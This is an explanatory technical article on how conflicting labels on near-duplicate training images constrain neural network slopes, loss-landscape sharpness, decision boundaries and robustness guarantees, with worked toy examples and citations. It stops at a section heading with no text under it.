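# How fitting near-duplicate inputs with conflicting labels undermines robustness guarantees for neural networks

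## Memorisation, adversarial distance and the assumption of separated classes

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's many numerical parameters, called weights, until the network reproduces the labels that people have attached to a collection of example pictures. These collections sometimes contain the same photograph twice under different labels. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found a photograph in CIFAR-100, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, with one copy labelled "girl" and the other "baby". In ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, they found a chair labelled both "folding chair" and "rocking chair".

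A robustness guarantee is a proof that changing an input by less than some radius will not change the network's output. Suppose two copies of a child's photograph differ by a few faint pixels, one is labelled "girl" and the other "baby", and a network has fitted both labels. Changing those pixels then changes the output, so no guarantee with a useful radius can hold for either copy. Many robustness theorems exclude this case by assuming that inputs with different labels are far apart. Whether the exclusion is harmless depends on how fitting such a pair affects a network and on how many such pairs real data contain.

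### Labels that conflict

For each training example, a network outputs a probability for every class. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the recorded label. The training loss is the average over all examples, and training lowers it by changing the weights in many small steps. Test error is the share of inputs the network labels wrongly, measured on inputs from the same source that were held back from training. A network interpolates when it outputs the recorded label of every training example, including the wrong labels. Label noise means training labels that differ from the true ones, and η is their share, so η = 0.1 in a set of 50,000 images means about 5,000 wrong labels.

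A conflicting pair consists of two identical or nearly identical training inputs with different labels, and δ is the distance between them. Label noise can produce such a pair, but so can ambiguity. A picture of a baby girl fits both "baby" and "girl", but a scheme with one label per picture allows only one of them. The way people build datasets makes conflicting pairs likely. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) recount in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that ImageNet's makers collected images from the web class by class, then asked paid workers only to confirm that the named object was present. A photograph collected under two class names could pass both checks.

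If δ = 0, interpolation is impossible, because a function has one output per input and must get at least one of the two labels wrong. Kisel and colleagues reserve the term "exact duplicate" for this case, where two images have no pixel differences. Their near-duplicates include cropped, blurred and recoloured copies and copies with added text. For example, one validation image labelled "computer mouse" is an altered copy of a training image labelled "mousetrap". If δ > 0, however small, the two inputs are distinct points, and a flexible enough function can fit both labels.

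Even a fairly small network is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels on distinct points. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. They first choose a direction along which all n points have different positions, which takes d weights. They then place n units along that direction, each of which is zero up to a threshold and rises linearly after it, with one threshold just before each point. Only the first unit is active at the first point, only the first two at the second, and so on, so they can solve for the n output weights in order without changing the network's output at earlier points. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights, while the networks they trained on images of that size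 had more than a million.

### How researchers establish memorisation

Ordinary training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, with a random one and training standard networks with unchanged settings. Without regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage complicated fits), a small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level. With the true labels, still without regularisation, it also reached 100% in training but 85.75% in testing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with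 the share of random labels.

Networks fitted random labels on both photographs and random pixels, but they began to do so sooner on random pixels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images lie further apart than natural images of one category, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels. This bears on conflicting pairs because, if the explanation is right, closeness between images delayed the fit but did not prevent it.

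The result surprised learning theorists, who had explained low test error by the model's limited capacity or by regularisation. Recent textbook treatments interpret it more narrowly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it shows only that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies the remaining puzzle as why a perfect fit to the original labels so often does no harm.

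The random-label experiment proves memorisation wholesale, since nothing else could produce the fit. In an ordinary dataset most labels follow from patterns that many examples share, and one needs a test for single examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied it. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and its i-th example (xᵢ, yᵢ), the memorisation score is

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without example i],

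where h is the resulting network and the probability covers the randomness of training. Say someone trains 100 networks with a picture of an unusual bird and 100 without it. If 98 of the first group and 5 of the second output the recorded label, the score is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. For a common bird the counts might be 100 and 97, and the score 0.03.

The definition gives the two copies of the child a high score. An interpolating network outputs "baby" for the copy with that label. Without that copy in the training set, the nearest remaining example is the other copy, labelled "girl", so the second term drops towards zero and the score approaches one. For exact duplicates, the first term can only be about one half, because the network must output the same label for both copies.

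The word "memorisation" has other uses, and Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) list six in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, including plain interpolation. Here it means fitting an example's label in a way that depends on having seen that example, which is what Feldman's score measures. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give less direct evidence of this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on the normal ImageNet labels and added one layer trained to predict a random label for each image, without letting this task influence the rest of the network. The extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The network's internal features therefore identify individual training images to a large extent, but this does not prove that the network needed any particular image to fit that image's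 true label.

### Why memorising can pay

Feldman also gave a reason why a good learner may have to memorise. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as species of bird seen from various angles, and many of them are rare. A training set of n examples will therefore contain many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. Some come from subpopulations so rare that they will hardly affect test accuracy, while others come from subpopulations with a frequency around 1/n, which will appear in testing. With only one example, the learner cannot tell which kind of subpopulation it came from, so it does best to fit every singleton, including outliers.

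In the simplest version of the model, expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons that the learner fails to fit. The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. Feldman gives the example of a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error. A learner that fits them badly loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best possible error is around 15%.

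Testing this directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet and compared, for each image, the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. On inspection, these were a mix of unusual and mislabelled pictures. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size, which is a real but small difference. There is stronger evidence in the test set, where accuracy on each of 1,298 images depended noticeably on a single memorised training image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. However, when Becker and colleagues penalised memorisation during training,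 test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet and fell on CIFAR-100, so the benefit of memorisation seems to depend on the data and the network.

None of this is a reason to fit both examples in a conflicting pair. In Feldman's model, all members of a subpopulation share one true label, so at most one of the two recorded labels can help. Feldman grants that memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary, and can be harmful, when it is surrounded by many correct examples of the same kind. But a training procedure that fits rare examples aggressively will also fit mislabelled ones. Larger networks do not solve this problem. Lukasik and colleagues found that most examples become less memorised as networks grow, but those that become more memorised are often ambiguous or mislabelled. Garg and colleagues also report that Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores do not identify the duplicates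 with differing labels, possibly because the networks did not fit their training data completely and because duplicates interfere with a method that works by leaving examples out.

### Distance, risk and separation

The study of adversarial examples began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network label it differently. One of their networks for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%, yet changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

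The adversarial distance of an input is the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies wrongly, and it is zero if the network misclassifies the input itself. Adversarial risk measures how common short adversarial distances are. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) defines it as the probability that a random input x has some point z within the attack radius r for which f(z) differs from the true label of x. At r = 0, this is the ordinary error rate.

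All of these quantities depend on how one measures distance. The ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two norms can rank two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image by 8/255, a common attack radius, is a change of 0.031 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ₂, while switching one colour value of one pixel from zero to full is a change of 1 in both. A small stamp of text therefore leaves two copies close in ℓ₂ and far apart in ℓ∞. A mirrored copy, which any viewer would call a near-duplicate, can be far away in either norm, so a pair that looks like a conflict does not always have a small δ.

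The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest rate at which its output changes per unit of change in its input. If the score of the leading class exceeds every other by m, and each score has Lipschitz constant L, then the label is guaranteed to stay the same under any input change shorter than m/(2L), because the leading score falls by at most L times the length of the change and any other score rises by at most as much. Computing a network's true robustness is generally intractable, so *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) works mainly with networks whose L is at most 1. However, *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that any classifier with zero training error must have a large Lipschitz constant near two very close training points of different classes.

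Separation, s, is the smallest distance between two differently labelled inputs, either in a dataset or in the distribution behind it. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) studies robust memorisation, which means fitting every training label and keeping it constant within a given radius of each training input. The radius cannot exceed s/2, because the balls around two differently labelled inputs must not overlap. Some definitions of separation include this factor of two. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls classes r-separated when they lie at least 2r apart, or s ≥ 2r in the notation here.

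### The inference and its weak point

With these terms the common expectation about robustness comes out as a short argument:

1. Inputs of different classes lie at least s apart, and s is much larger than the attack radius r.
2. The network generalises: its test error is low, so it is right on nearly all typical inputs.
3. A small change to a typical input leaves its true class the same, and the network's output should stay the same too.
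4. The network's errors should therefore lie far from typical inputs.

Szegedy and colleagues expected roughly this, reasoning that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", but their experiments contradicted it. Even with perfect labels, the third step does not follow from the second. Test error measures the total probability of the inputs a network misclassifies, and those inputs can be very close to typical ones even when their total probability is almost zero.

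Label conflicts affect the first step in two ways. If the child's photograph belongs to both classes, the classes themselves touch and the premise is false for the distribution. If one of the labels is a mistake, the true classes may still be far apart, but the network trains on the recorded labels, and in the training set the separation is at most δ. In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found one duplicate with more than one label, which makes the separation of the training set zero. After they set aside three of the 73,257 images, the separation was 0.094 in ℓ∞, about three times the usual attack radius.

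Whether setting three images aside seems reasonable depends on the kind of guarantee. A single conflicting pair breaks a guarantee that covers every training input, but it may barely change a bound on adversarial risk. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that agrees with the truth everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. If single points have zero probability, its test error is zero even though it fits every wrong label, which is an extreme case of benign overfitting. But any input within r of one of those points has an adversarial distance of at most r. If the true classes are well separated, the classifier's adversarial risk is the probability that an input falls in one of those neighbourhoods, which can be negligible for one wrong label and large for several thousand.

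## What one conflicting pair does to the function and the loss landscape

A neural network's outputs change continuously with the input, so it cannot confine its errors to isolated points. If it fits two nearby inputs with different labels, its output must change somewhere between them. Two points are enough to work out how steep that change is, how close to them it brings the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the predicted class switches), and how it affects the weights.

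### Exact duplicates

Take several copies of one photograph and suppose that a share q of them carry the label "girl" and the rest "baby". The network outputs the same probability p of "girl" for every copy, so the average loss over the copies is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Expected cross-entropy loss is lowest only when the predicted probability p equals the label frequency q, and no training can remove the loss that remains. That loss is ln 2 = 0.693 per example for a one-to-one conflict, where the best p is one half, and 0.325 for a nine-to-one conflict. In a training set of 50,000 images, a single one-to-one pair raises the average loss by only about 0.00003, too little to notice in a training curve. With squared error and targets of +1 and −1, the best output is the average label, which is 0 for a one-to-one conflict and 0.8 for a nine-to-one conflict.

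Exact duplicates with conflicting labels harm robustness without forcing the function to be steep anywhere. A prediction of one half for each of the two classes puts the photograph on the decision boundary.

At this optimum, the gradients of the two copies are nonzero but sum to zero. In a one-to-one conflict, raising the score for "girl" lowers the loss on one copy exactly as fast as it raises the loss on the other. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. If a batch contains only one of the two copies, the step moves the weights away from the optimum.

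In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) used such a conflict to refute a published robustness certificate. The certificate bounded how much the loss on an example could rise when the input changes. It used only curvature because it assumed that each example's gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss. Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0, so the optimal probability of class 1 is 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a copy labelled 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the certificate allowed. The guarantee about the loss therefore fails, although the predicted class stays the same. Opazo repairs the bound by restoring the missing gradient term.

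### Near-duplicates: the slope and the boundary

Now suppose the two inputs are a distance δ > 0 apart, and the network has a single output f whose sign gives the class. Suppose also that the network fits the pair with f = +1 at one input and f = −1 at the other.

1. The output changes by 2 over a distance δ, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at least 2/δ.
2. Because f is continuous, it equals zero somewhere on the straight line between the inputs. The distances from that point to the two inputs add up to δ, so a decision boundary lies within δ/2 of at least one of them.

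Both statements are theorems about continuous functions, so they hold for every architecture and training method. They also hold in any norm, as long as the slope and the distance are measured in the same one. For example, if two CIFAR images are 0.02 apart in ℓ∞, a network that fits them with different labels has a boundary within 0.01 of one of them, which is about a third of the usual attack radius of 0.031. The argument is almost the same with more than two classes. Along the line from the first image to the second, the prediction must leave the first class at some point and enter the second class at that point or later, so the distances from the two images to their nearest boundaries add up to at most δ.

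The second bound does not determine which input is close to the boundary. Suppose both photographs show a baby, but one is labelled incorrectly. The mislabelled photograph then has an adversarial distance of zero. The adversarial distance of the correctly labelled one is at most δ, and it is δ/2 or less only if the boundary runs at or before the midpoint. A network could in principle confine its error to a tiny region around the mislabelled input, but its slope there would have to be much steeper.

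Of the two bounds, only the one on the slope depends on the network's confidence. A network that outputs +0.001 and −0.001 fits both labels with a slope of only 0.002/δ, but the boundary still passes between the inputs. Multiplying all outputs by a constant changes the slope but doesn't move the boundary. A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant divides the output by the slope, so this scaling cancels, and at least one of the two inputs has a certified radius of at most δ/2.

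Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and f is now the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities). If the slope of f cannot exceed S, the average loss on the pair is at least ln(1 + e^(−Sδ/2)). With S = 10 and δ = 0.01 this is 0.668, only slightly below the minimum of 0.693 for exact duplicates. When the slope is limited, a sufficiently close pair therefore has nearly the same effect as exact duplicates. To bring the loss down to 0.01, a network must give each recorded label a probability of about 0.99, which requires a slope of at least 9.2/δ.

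### A network small enough to solve

Whether training finds such a steep function, and what the loss looks like around it, depends on the architecture. The simplest network with two layers has one hidden unit and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Let the inputs be (1, δ/2) with target +1 and (1, −δ/2) with target −1. The first coordinate stands for everything the two photographs have in common, and the second for the few pixels in which they differ. The loss is the mean of half the squared error. Writing out the two outputs, aw₁ + aw₂δ/2 and aw₁ − aw₂δ/2, and collecting terms gives

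loss = ½(aw₁)² + ½(1 − aw₂δ/2)².

At the start of training both outputs are near zero, so the first example contributes −a to the gradient for w₁ and the second +a. These average to zero, and the network learns nothing from the shared coordinate. For w₂ the two contributions have the same sign but a size of only aδ/2, because the inputs barely differ in that coordinate. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, observed opposing gradients in large trained networks too.

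The delay is easy to calculate when the steps are very small. If a and w₂ both start at 0.1 and w₁ starts at 0, the product q = aw₂ follows the logistic equation dq/dt = δq(1 − δq/2), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The outputs reach ±0.99 at t = 122 if δ = 0.1 and at t = 1,450 if δ = 0.01. If both targets were +1, and a and w₁ started at 0.1 with w₂ at 0, the outputs would reach 0.99 at t = 4.6.

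The loss is zero only if w₁ = 0 and aw₂ = 2/δ. The slope of the function is then 2/δ, the smallest that the two-point bound allows, and the boundary runs midway between the inputs.

Sharpness at this solution comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along one direction in weight space. Here the three eigenvalues are

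a², (δ²/4)(a² + w₂²), and 0.

The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which a grows and w₂ shrinks while their product stays the same. If the layers are balanced (a = w₂ = √(2/δ)), the other two eigenvalues are 2/δ and δ. For small δ the largest is 2/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.1 and 200 at δ = 0.01.

The loss is sharp along w₁, the weight on the shared coordinate, even though the fit does not use that coordinate. The outer weight a has to be large to magnify the tiny difference between the inputs, so it also magnifies any error in w₁. At δ = 0.01, a is about 14, so changing w₁ from 0 to 0.1 adds about 1.4 to both outputs. This raises the second output from −1 to about +0.4, and the network misclassifies the second input.

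This curvature limits the step size. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with step size γ multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − γλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The displacement shrinks only if γ < 2/λ. At the balanced solution, λ = 2/δ, so gradient descent is stable there only for step sizes below δ. At δ = 0.01, covering the training time of 1,450 with a fixed step size therefore takes more than 145,000 steps.

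The analysis above is exact for the small network, but the effect of larger step sizes is harder to predict. At those step sizes, w₁ oscillates with growing amplitude once a is large enough, and the oscillation makes a smaller because the gradient for a contains the term aw₁². Gradient descent may therefore leave the balanced solution and settle at another that fits the pair equally well, with a smaller a and a larger w₂.

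### The same function with a different sharpness

Any weights with w₁ = 0 and aw₂ = 2/δ give the same function. With a = 1 and w₂ = 2/δ, the two nonzero eigenvalues are 1 and 1 + δ²/4, so the minimum is almost as flat at δ = 0.01 as at δ = 0.1. For δ = 0.01 the possibilities include:

| a | w₂ | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Largest stable step size | Input slope | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
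| 1 | 200 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 14.1 | 14.1 | 200 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 1 | 40,000 | 0.00005 | 200 | 0.005 |

Unlike the input slope, sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output the same, but divides one block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies another by α². Rescaling can therefore turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once.

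Dinh and colleagues used this argument against the belief that flat minima generalise better. It applies equally to the belief that fitting conflicting pairs produces sharp minima, so the sharpness of a minimum does not prove whether a network fitted such a pair.

The usual reply is that training does not set the scaling arbitrarily. In the small network, training with infinitely small steps keeps a² − w₁² − w₂² constant, because a and the first-layer weights affect the output only through their product. If all weights start near zero, the layers therefore stay nearly balanced. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, give the same defence for ReLU networks, where a similar quantity hardly changes during training. They also trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and measured the size of its first layer. The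 size rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and then only to 2.27 by step 50,000.

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) cites further results in support of balance, including a proof that weight decay makes the layers increasingly balanced. It also derives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue for balanced linear networks of any depth. For the conflicting pair, the bound is (2/δ)^(2(L − 1)/L), where L is the number of layers. With two layers, this equals the 2/δ found above. With δ = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1,170 for three layers and at least 2,830 for four, so the balanced solution gets sharper with depth even though the function stays the same.

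Fitting a conflicting pair therefore provably leads to a sharp minimum in balanced linear networks. This plausibly extends to practical networks, depending on how balanced they are.

Another response is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling cannot change. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used such measures and found that tighter decision boundaries can raise sharpness even in networks that generalise perfectly. But other changes to the weights also preserve the function. Opazo shows that adding the same vector to every row of the last layer can make a common approximation to relative flatness, one of these measures, arbitrarily large. This shifts all class scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same.

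Input slopes also depend on how the inputs are represented, as Dinh and colleagues point out. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, δ becomes 255 times larger and the slope 255 times smaller. The attack radius also becomes 255 times larger, so its size relative to δ, which is what matters for robustness, stays the same. Preprocessing that stretches some directions more than others does change this ratio.

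### From weight gradients to input gradients

Sharpness and input slope still have a connection, which Ma and Ying derived from the way a network's first layer works. The input x affects the output only through the product W₁x, where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights. Let g be the derivative of the output with respect to that product. Then

- the gradient with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, and its size is ‖g‖ ‖x‖;
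- the gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀg, and its size is at most ‖W₁‖ ‖g‖.

The input gradient is therefore at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times the weight gradient. Intuitively, a small change to the input has the same effect on W₁x as a suitable small change to W₁, so a network that is insensitive to changes in its weights cannot be very sensitive to its input.

For squared error, at weights that interpolate, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals the average squared size of the weight gradients. Combining the two facts gives

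average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) × (sum of Hessian eigenvalues),

where the average and the minimum run over the training inputs.

In the small network with δ = 0.01, the left side of the inequality is 200² = 40,000 for every choice of a. At the balanced solution, ‖W₁‖² and the sum of eigenvalues are both about 200, so the right side is almost exactly 40,000. With a = 1, the sum of eigenvalues is only 2, but ‖W₁‖² is 40,000, so the right side is about 80,000. The inequality holds in both cases, and the steep slope can come from either a sharp minimum or a large first layer.

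Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object to the factor ‖W₁‖²/min ‖xᵢ‖² because it varies so much between experiments. Ma and Ying found that weight gradients and input gradients correlate strongly across networks trained with different step sizes and batch sizes. Chen and colleagues argue that the inequality alone cannot explain this, because the variation in the factor could make the correlation with sharpness positive or negative. They derive steadier bounds that take all layers into account, and versions that use a rescaling-invariant sharpness.

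The inequality concerns gradients at the training inputs, but for a conflicting pair the two-point bound guarantees a steep slope only somewhere between the two inputs. This does not matter in a linear network, where the slope is the same everywhere, but a nonlinear network could be almost flat at both inputs and drop steeply between them.

Ma and Ying close this gap by assuming that small changes to the weights do not make the weight gradients much larger. This lets them bound how much the output can change near each training input, at any solution where stochastic gradient descent is stable. Their theorem implies that a stable solution that fits a very close conflicting pair must have large first-layer weights, come from a small step size or break the smoothness assumption. The bound grows with the number of training examples and weights, so it gives no useful numerical threshold for large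 networks. Their separate bound on generalisation assumes that all labels come from one function with a limited slope, which rules out very close conflicting pairs.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy loss on the conflicting pair has no finite optimum. It keeps falling as the log-odds of the recorded labels grow, and the slope between the two inputs grows with them. Sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, does not keep growing. In the small network with balanced layers and w₁ = 0, let P be the probability on each recorded label and z = ln(P/(1 − P)) its log-odds. The slope is 2z/δ, and for small δ the largest Hessian eigenvalue is (2z/δ)P(1 − P). As the network becomes certain, P(1 − P) shrinks to zero faster than z grows, so the eigenvalue also goes to zero for a fixed δ.

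At δ = 0.01 the eigenvalue peaks at about 45, when P is 0.82 and the slope is 309. At P = 0.99 the slope has risen to 919 and the eigenvalue has fallen to 9. At P = 0.999 the slope is 1,381 and the eigenvalue is 1.4. A network that has fitted the pair very confidently therefore sits in a flat part of the loss, although its function is steeper than at any earlier point in the fit. To get there, gradient descent has to pass the peak, and it is stable there only if the step size is below about 4.5δ.

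Chen and colleagues warn more generally that large weights and a low cross-entropy loss can make a minimum look flat when it is not a good solution. When they examined 181 vision transformers trained with cross-entropy, they calculated sharpness as if the loss were squared error.

### Nonlinear networks

The slow start carries over to very wide nonlinear networks. In the limit of infinite width, a fixed matrix called the neural tangent kernel governs how training changes the outputs. Its entries are the inner products between the weight gradients of the training examples. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) computes this matrix for two unit-length inputs separated by a small angle θ, which is nearly equal to δ. After normalisation, the eigenvalue is close to 2 for equal labels and about Lθ/2π for opposite labels, where L is the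 depth. Each eigenvalue sets the speed at which training removes the corresponding part of the error. At a depth of 5 and an angle of 0.01, opposite labels are about 250 times slower to learn than equal ones.

If the two inputs are identical, the smaller eigenvalue is zero and training cannot separate their outputs. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (2025) states this as the degenerate case of its analysis. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) derives an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue from the fact that a network's features for two close inputs are nearly equal.

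Marreddy and Liu argue that training is usually much faster than the smallest eigenvalue suggests because real labels mostly lie along directions with large eigenvalues. Their proof assumes that labels differ by at most a constant times the distance between inputs. A conflicting pair with targets ±1 satisfies this only if the constant is at least 2/δ, and the pair's labels lie entirely along the slow direction.

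In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) studied a finite-width network with one hidden layer, a smooth nonlinearity, random starting weights and fixed output weights. They proved that if two unit-length inputs a distance δ apart are to get outputs that differ by 2, then with high probability the first-layer weights must move at least a constant times 1/δ from where they started, apart from a small correction. In the small linear network with *a* fixed at 1, w₂ likewise has to reach 2/δ.

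Step size also limits what a nonlinear network can fit, at least in one dimension. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied two-layer networks with a single numerical input and noisy labels. They proved that gradient descent can settle only at functions whose weighted total change in slope is at most roughly 1/γ, plus a term for the noise and the error. Fitting a conflicting pair among other data of moderate size requires the slope to reach 2/δ in magnitude and then return, so step sizes much larger than δ should prevent the fit wherever the weighting is not small.

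This limit applies to the function itself, so rescaling the layers cannot get around it. The small linear network has a flat solution because the hidden value w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is the derivative of the output with respect to a, is only ±1 at the two inputs. At an input with x₂ = 1, it would be 2/δ. If a larger network must also fit such inputs, with other units correcting the output there, a small a and a large w₂ no longer give a flat minimum.

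### Early stopping and weight decay

The conflict takes so long to learn that stopping training early leaves it unfitted. In the small network, both outputs are still near zero at that stage, which is the same prediction exact duplicates would receive. The network therefore favors neither class when there is one copy with each label. If nine copies have the right label and one has the wrong label, the labels average 0.8 and the network predicts the right class for all ten.

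Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume that inputs form tight clusters, each with a single true class. With targets of ±1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. After a limited number of training steps, a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer predicts the true class throughout each cluster, including at the mislabelled training inputs. When they replaced half of the labels at random in an experiment on handwritten digits, an early-stopped network still assigned nearly all training images their true labels. The theorem requires a majority of correct labels near each wrong one, so it does not cover an isolated pair.

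Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss equal to β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. For any product aw₂, the penalty is smallest when the layers are balanced. If δ is greater than 2β, the optimal outputs are ±(1 − 2β/δ). If δ is 2β or less, the penalty outweighs the gain from fitting the pair, and both outputs are zero. With β = 0.001, a pair at distance 0.1 gets outputs of ±0.98, a pair at distance 0.01 gets ±0.8, and pairs at distance 0.002 or less get zero. The slope never exceeds 1/(4β), or 250 for this β, however close the pair. In a larger dataset the pair contributes less to the average loss, so the same β also suppresses pairs that are farther apart.

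Weight decay makes the network less confident and its function less steep, but the boundary stays midway between the two inputs as long as their outputs have opposite signs. The adversarial distance increases only when the penalty is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the pair.

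## Theorems that assume well-separated classes

Unlike the two-point bounds, theorems that guarantee robustness usually exclude conflicting pairs by assuming a minimum separation s between classes. If both inputs in a conflicting pair are correctly labeled, this assumption is false for every s greater than δ. Setting s = δ to satisfy it may make the guaranteed radius too small to matter. Even without conflicting pairs, many of these theorems prove only that some robust classifier exists, which does not guarantee that training will produce one.

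### A robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues proved the simplest of these theorems. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, in whichever norm one has chosen. Then some classifier labels every input correctly and keeps that label within a radius r. The proof constructs it:

1. For each class i, let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class. The score of the class is Dᵢ(x)/r.
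2. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest score.
3. At an input of class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2.
4. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by at most r changes each score by at most 1. The score of y is then at most 1 and every other score is at least 1, so y still has the smallest score. A tie is possible only if the input moves by exactly r and another class lies exactly 2r away.

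With two classes, the single function f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x))/(2r) is enough, and its sign gives the class. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r, and its value on actual inputs is at least 1 or at most −1. If the closest two inputs from different classes are δ apart, the largest possible r is δ/2 and the Lipschitz constant is 2/δ, the smallest that the two-point bound allows.

The guaranteed radius r shrinks in proportion to δ. Yang and colleagues measured a separation of 0.212 in ℓ∞ between differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images, which would allow r = 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius of 0.031. If the distribution also contained a truly ambiguous pair at distance 0.02, r would fall to 0.01 and the Lipschitz constant would rise from about 9 to 100. The theorem does not cover exact duplicates in different classes, because its definition of separation assumes that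 classes do not overlap.

The theorem has one radius r for the whole input space, but the classifier it constructs predicts the class of the nearest possible input, a rule that does not involve r. If the nearest input of another class is a distance D from x, the prediction stays the same for any change to x shorter than D/2. An ambiguous pair therefore lowers the radius that holds for the whole space but does not affect the robustness of inputs far away from it, so most inputs may keep the radius they had.

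A wrong label doesn't violate the theorem's separation assumption, which concerns the true classes. But the classifier in the proof gives the mislabelled image its true label, so the theorem provides no guarantee for a network that fits the wrong label.

The construction also requires knowing every possible input of each class. Yang and colleagues note that it resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, but differs from it on any finite sample. They acknowledge that their measurements cover finite datasets, while the theorem needs separation across the whole distribution. They answer that images close to another class, if they exist, are too rare to have appeared in the test sets. This is a good reason to think high robust accuracy is possible on those test sets, but a weaker reason to expect perfect robustness on new images.

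### Robust memorisation

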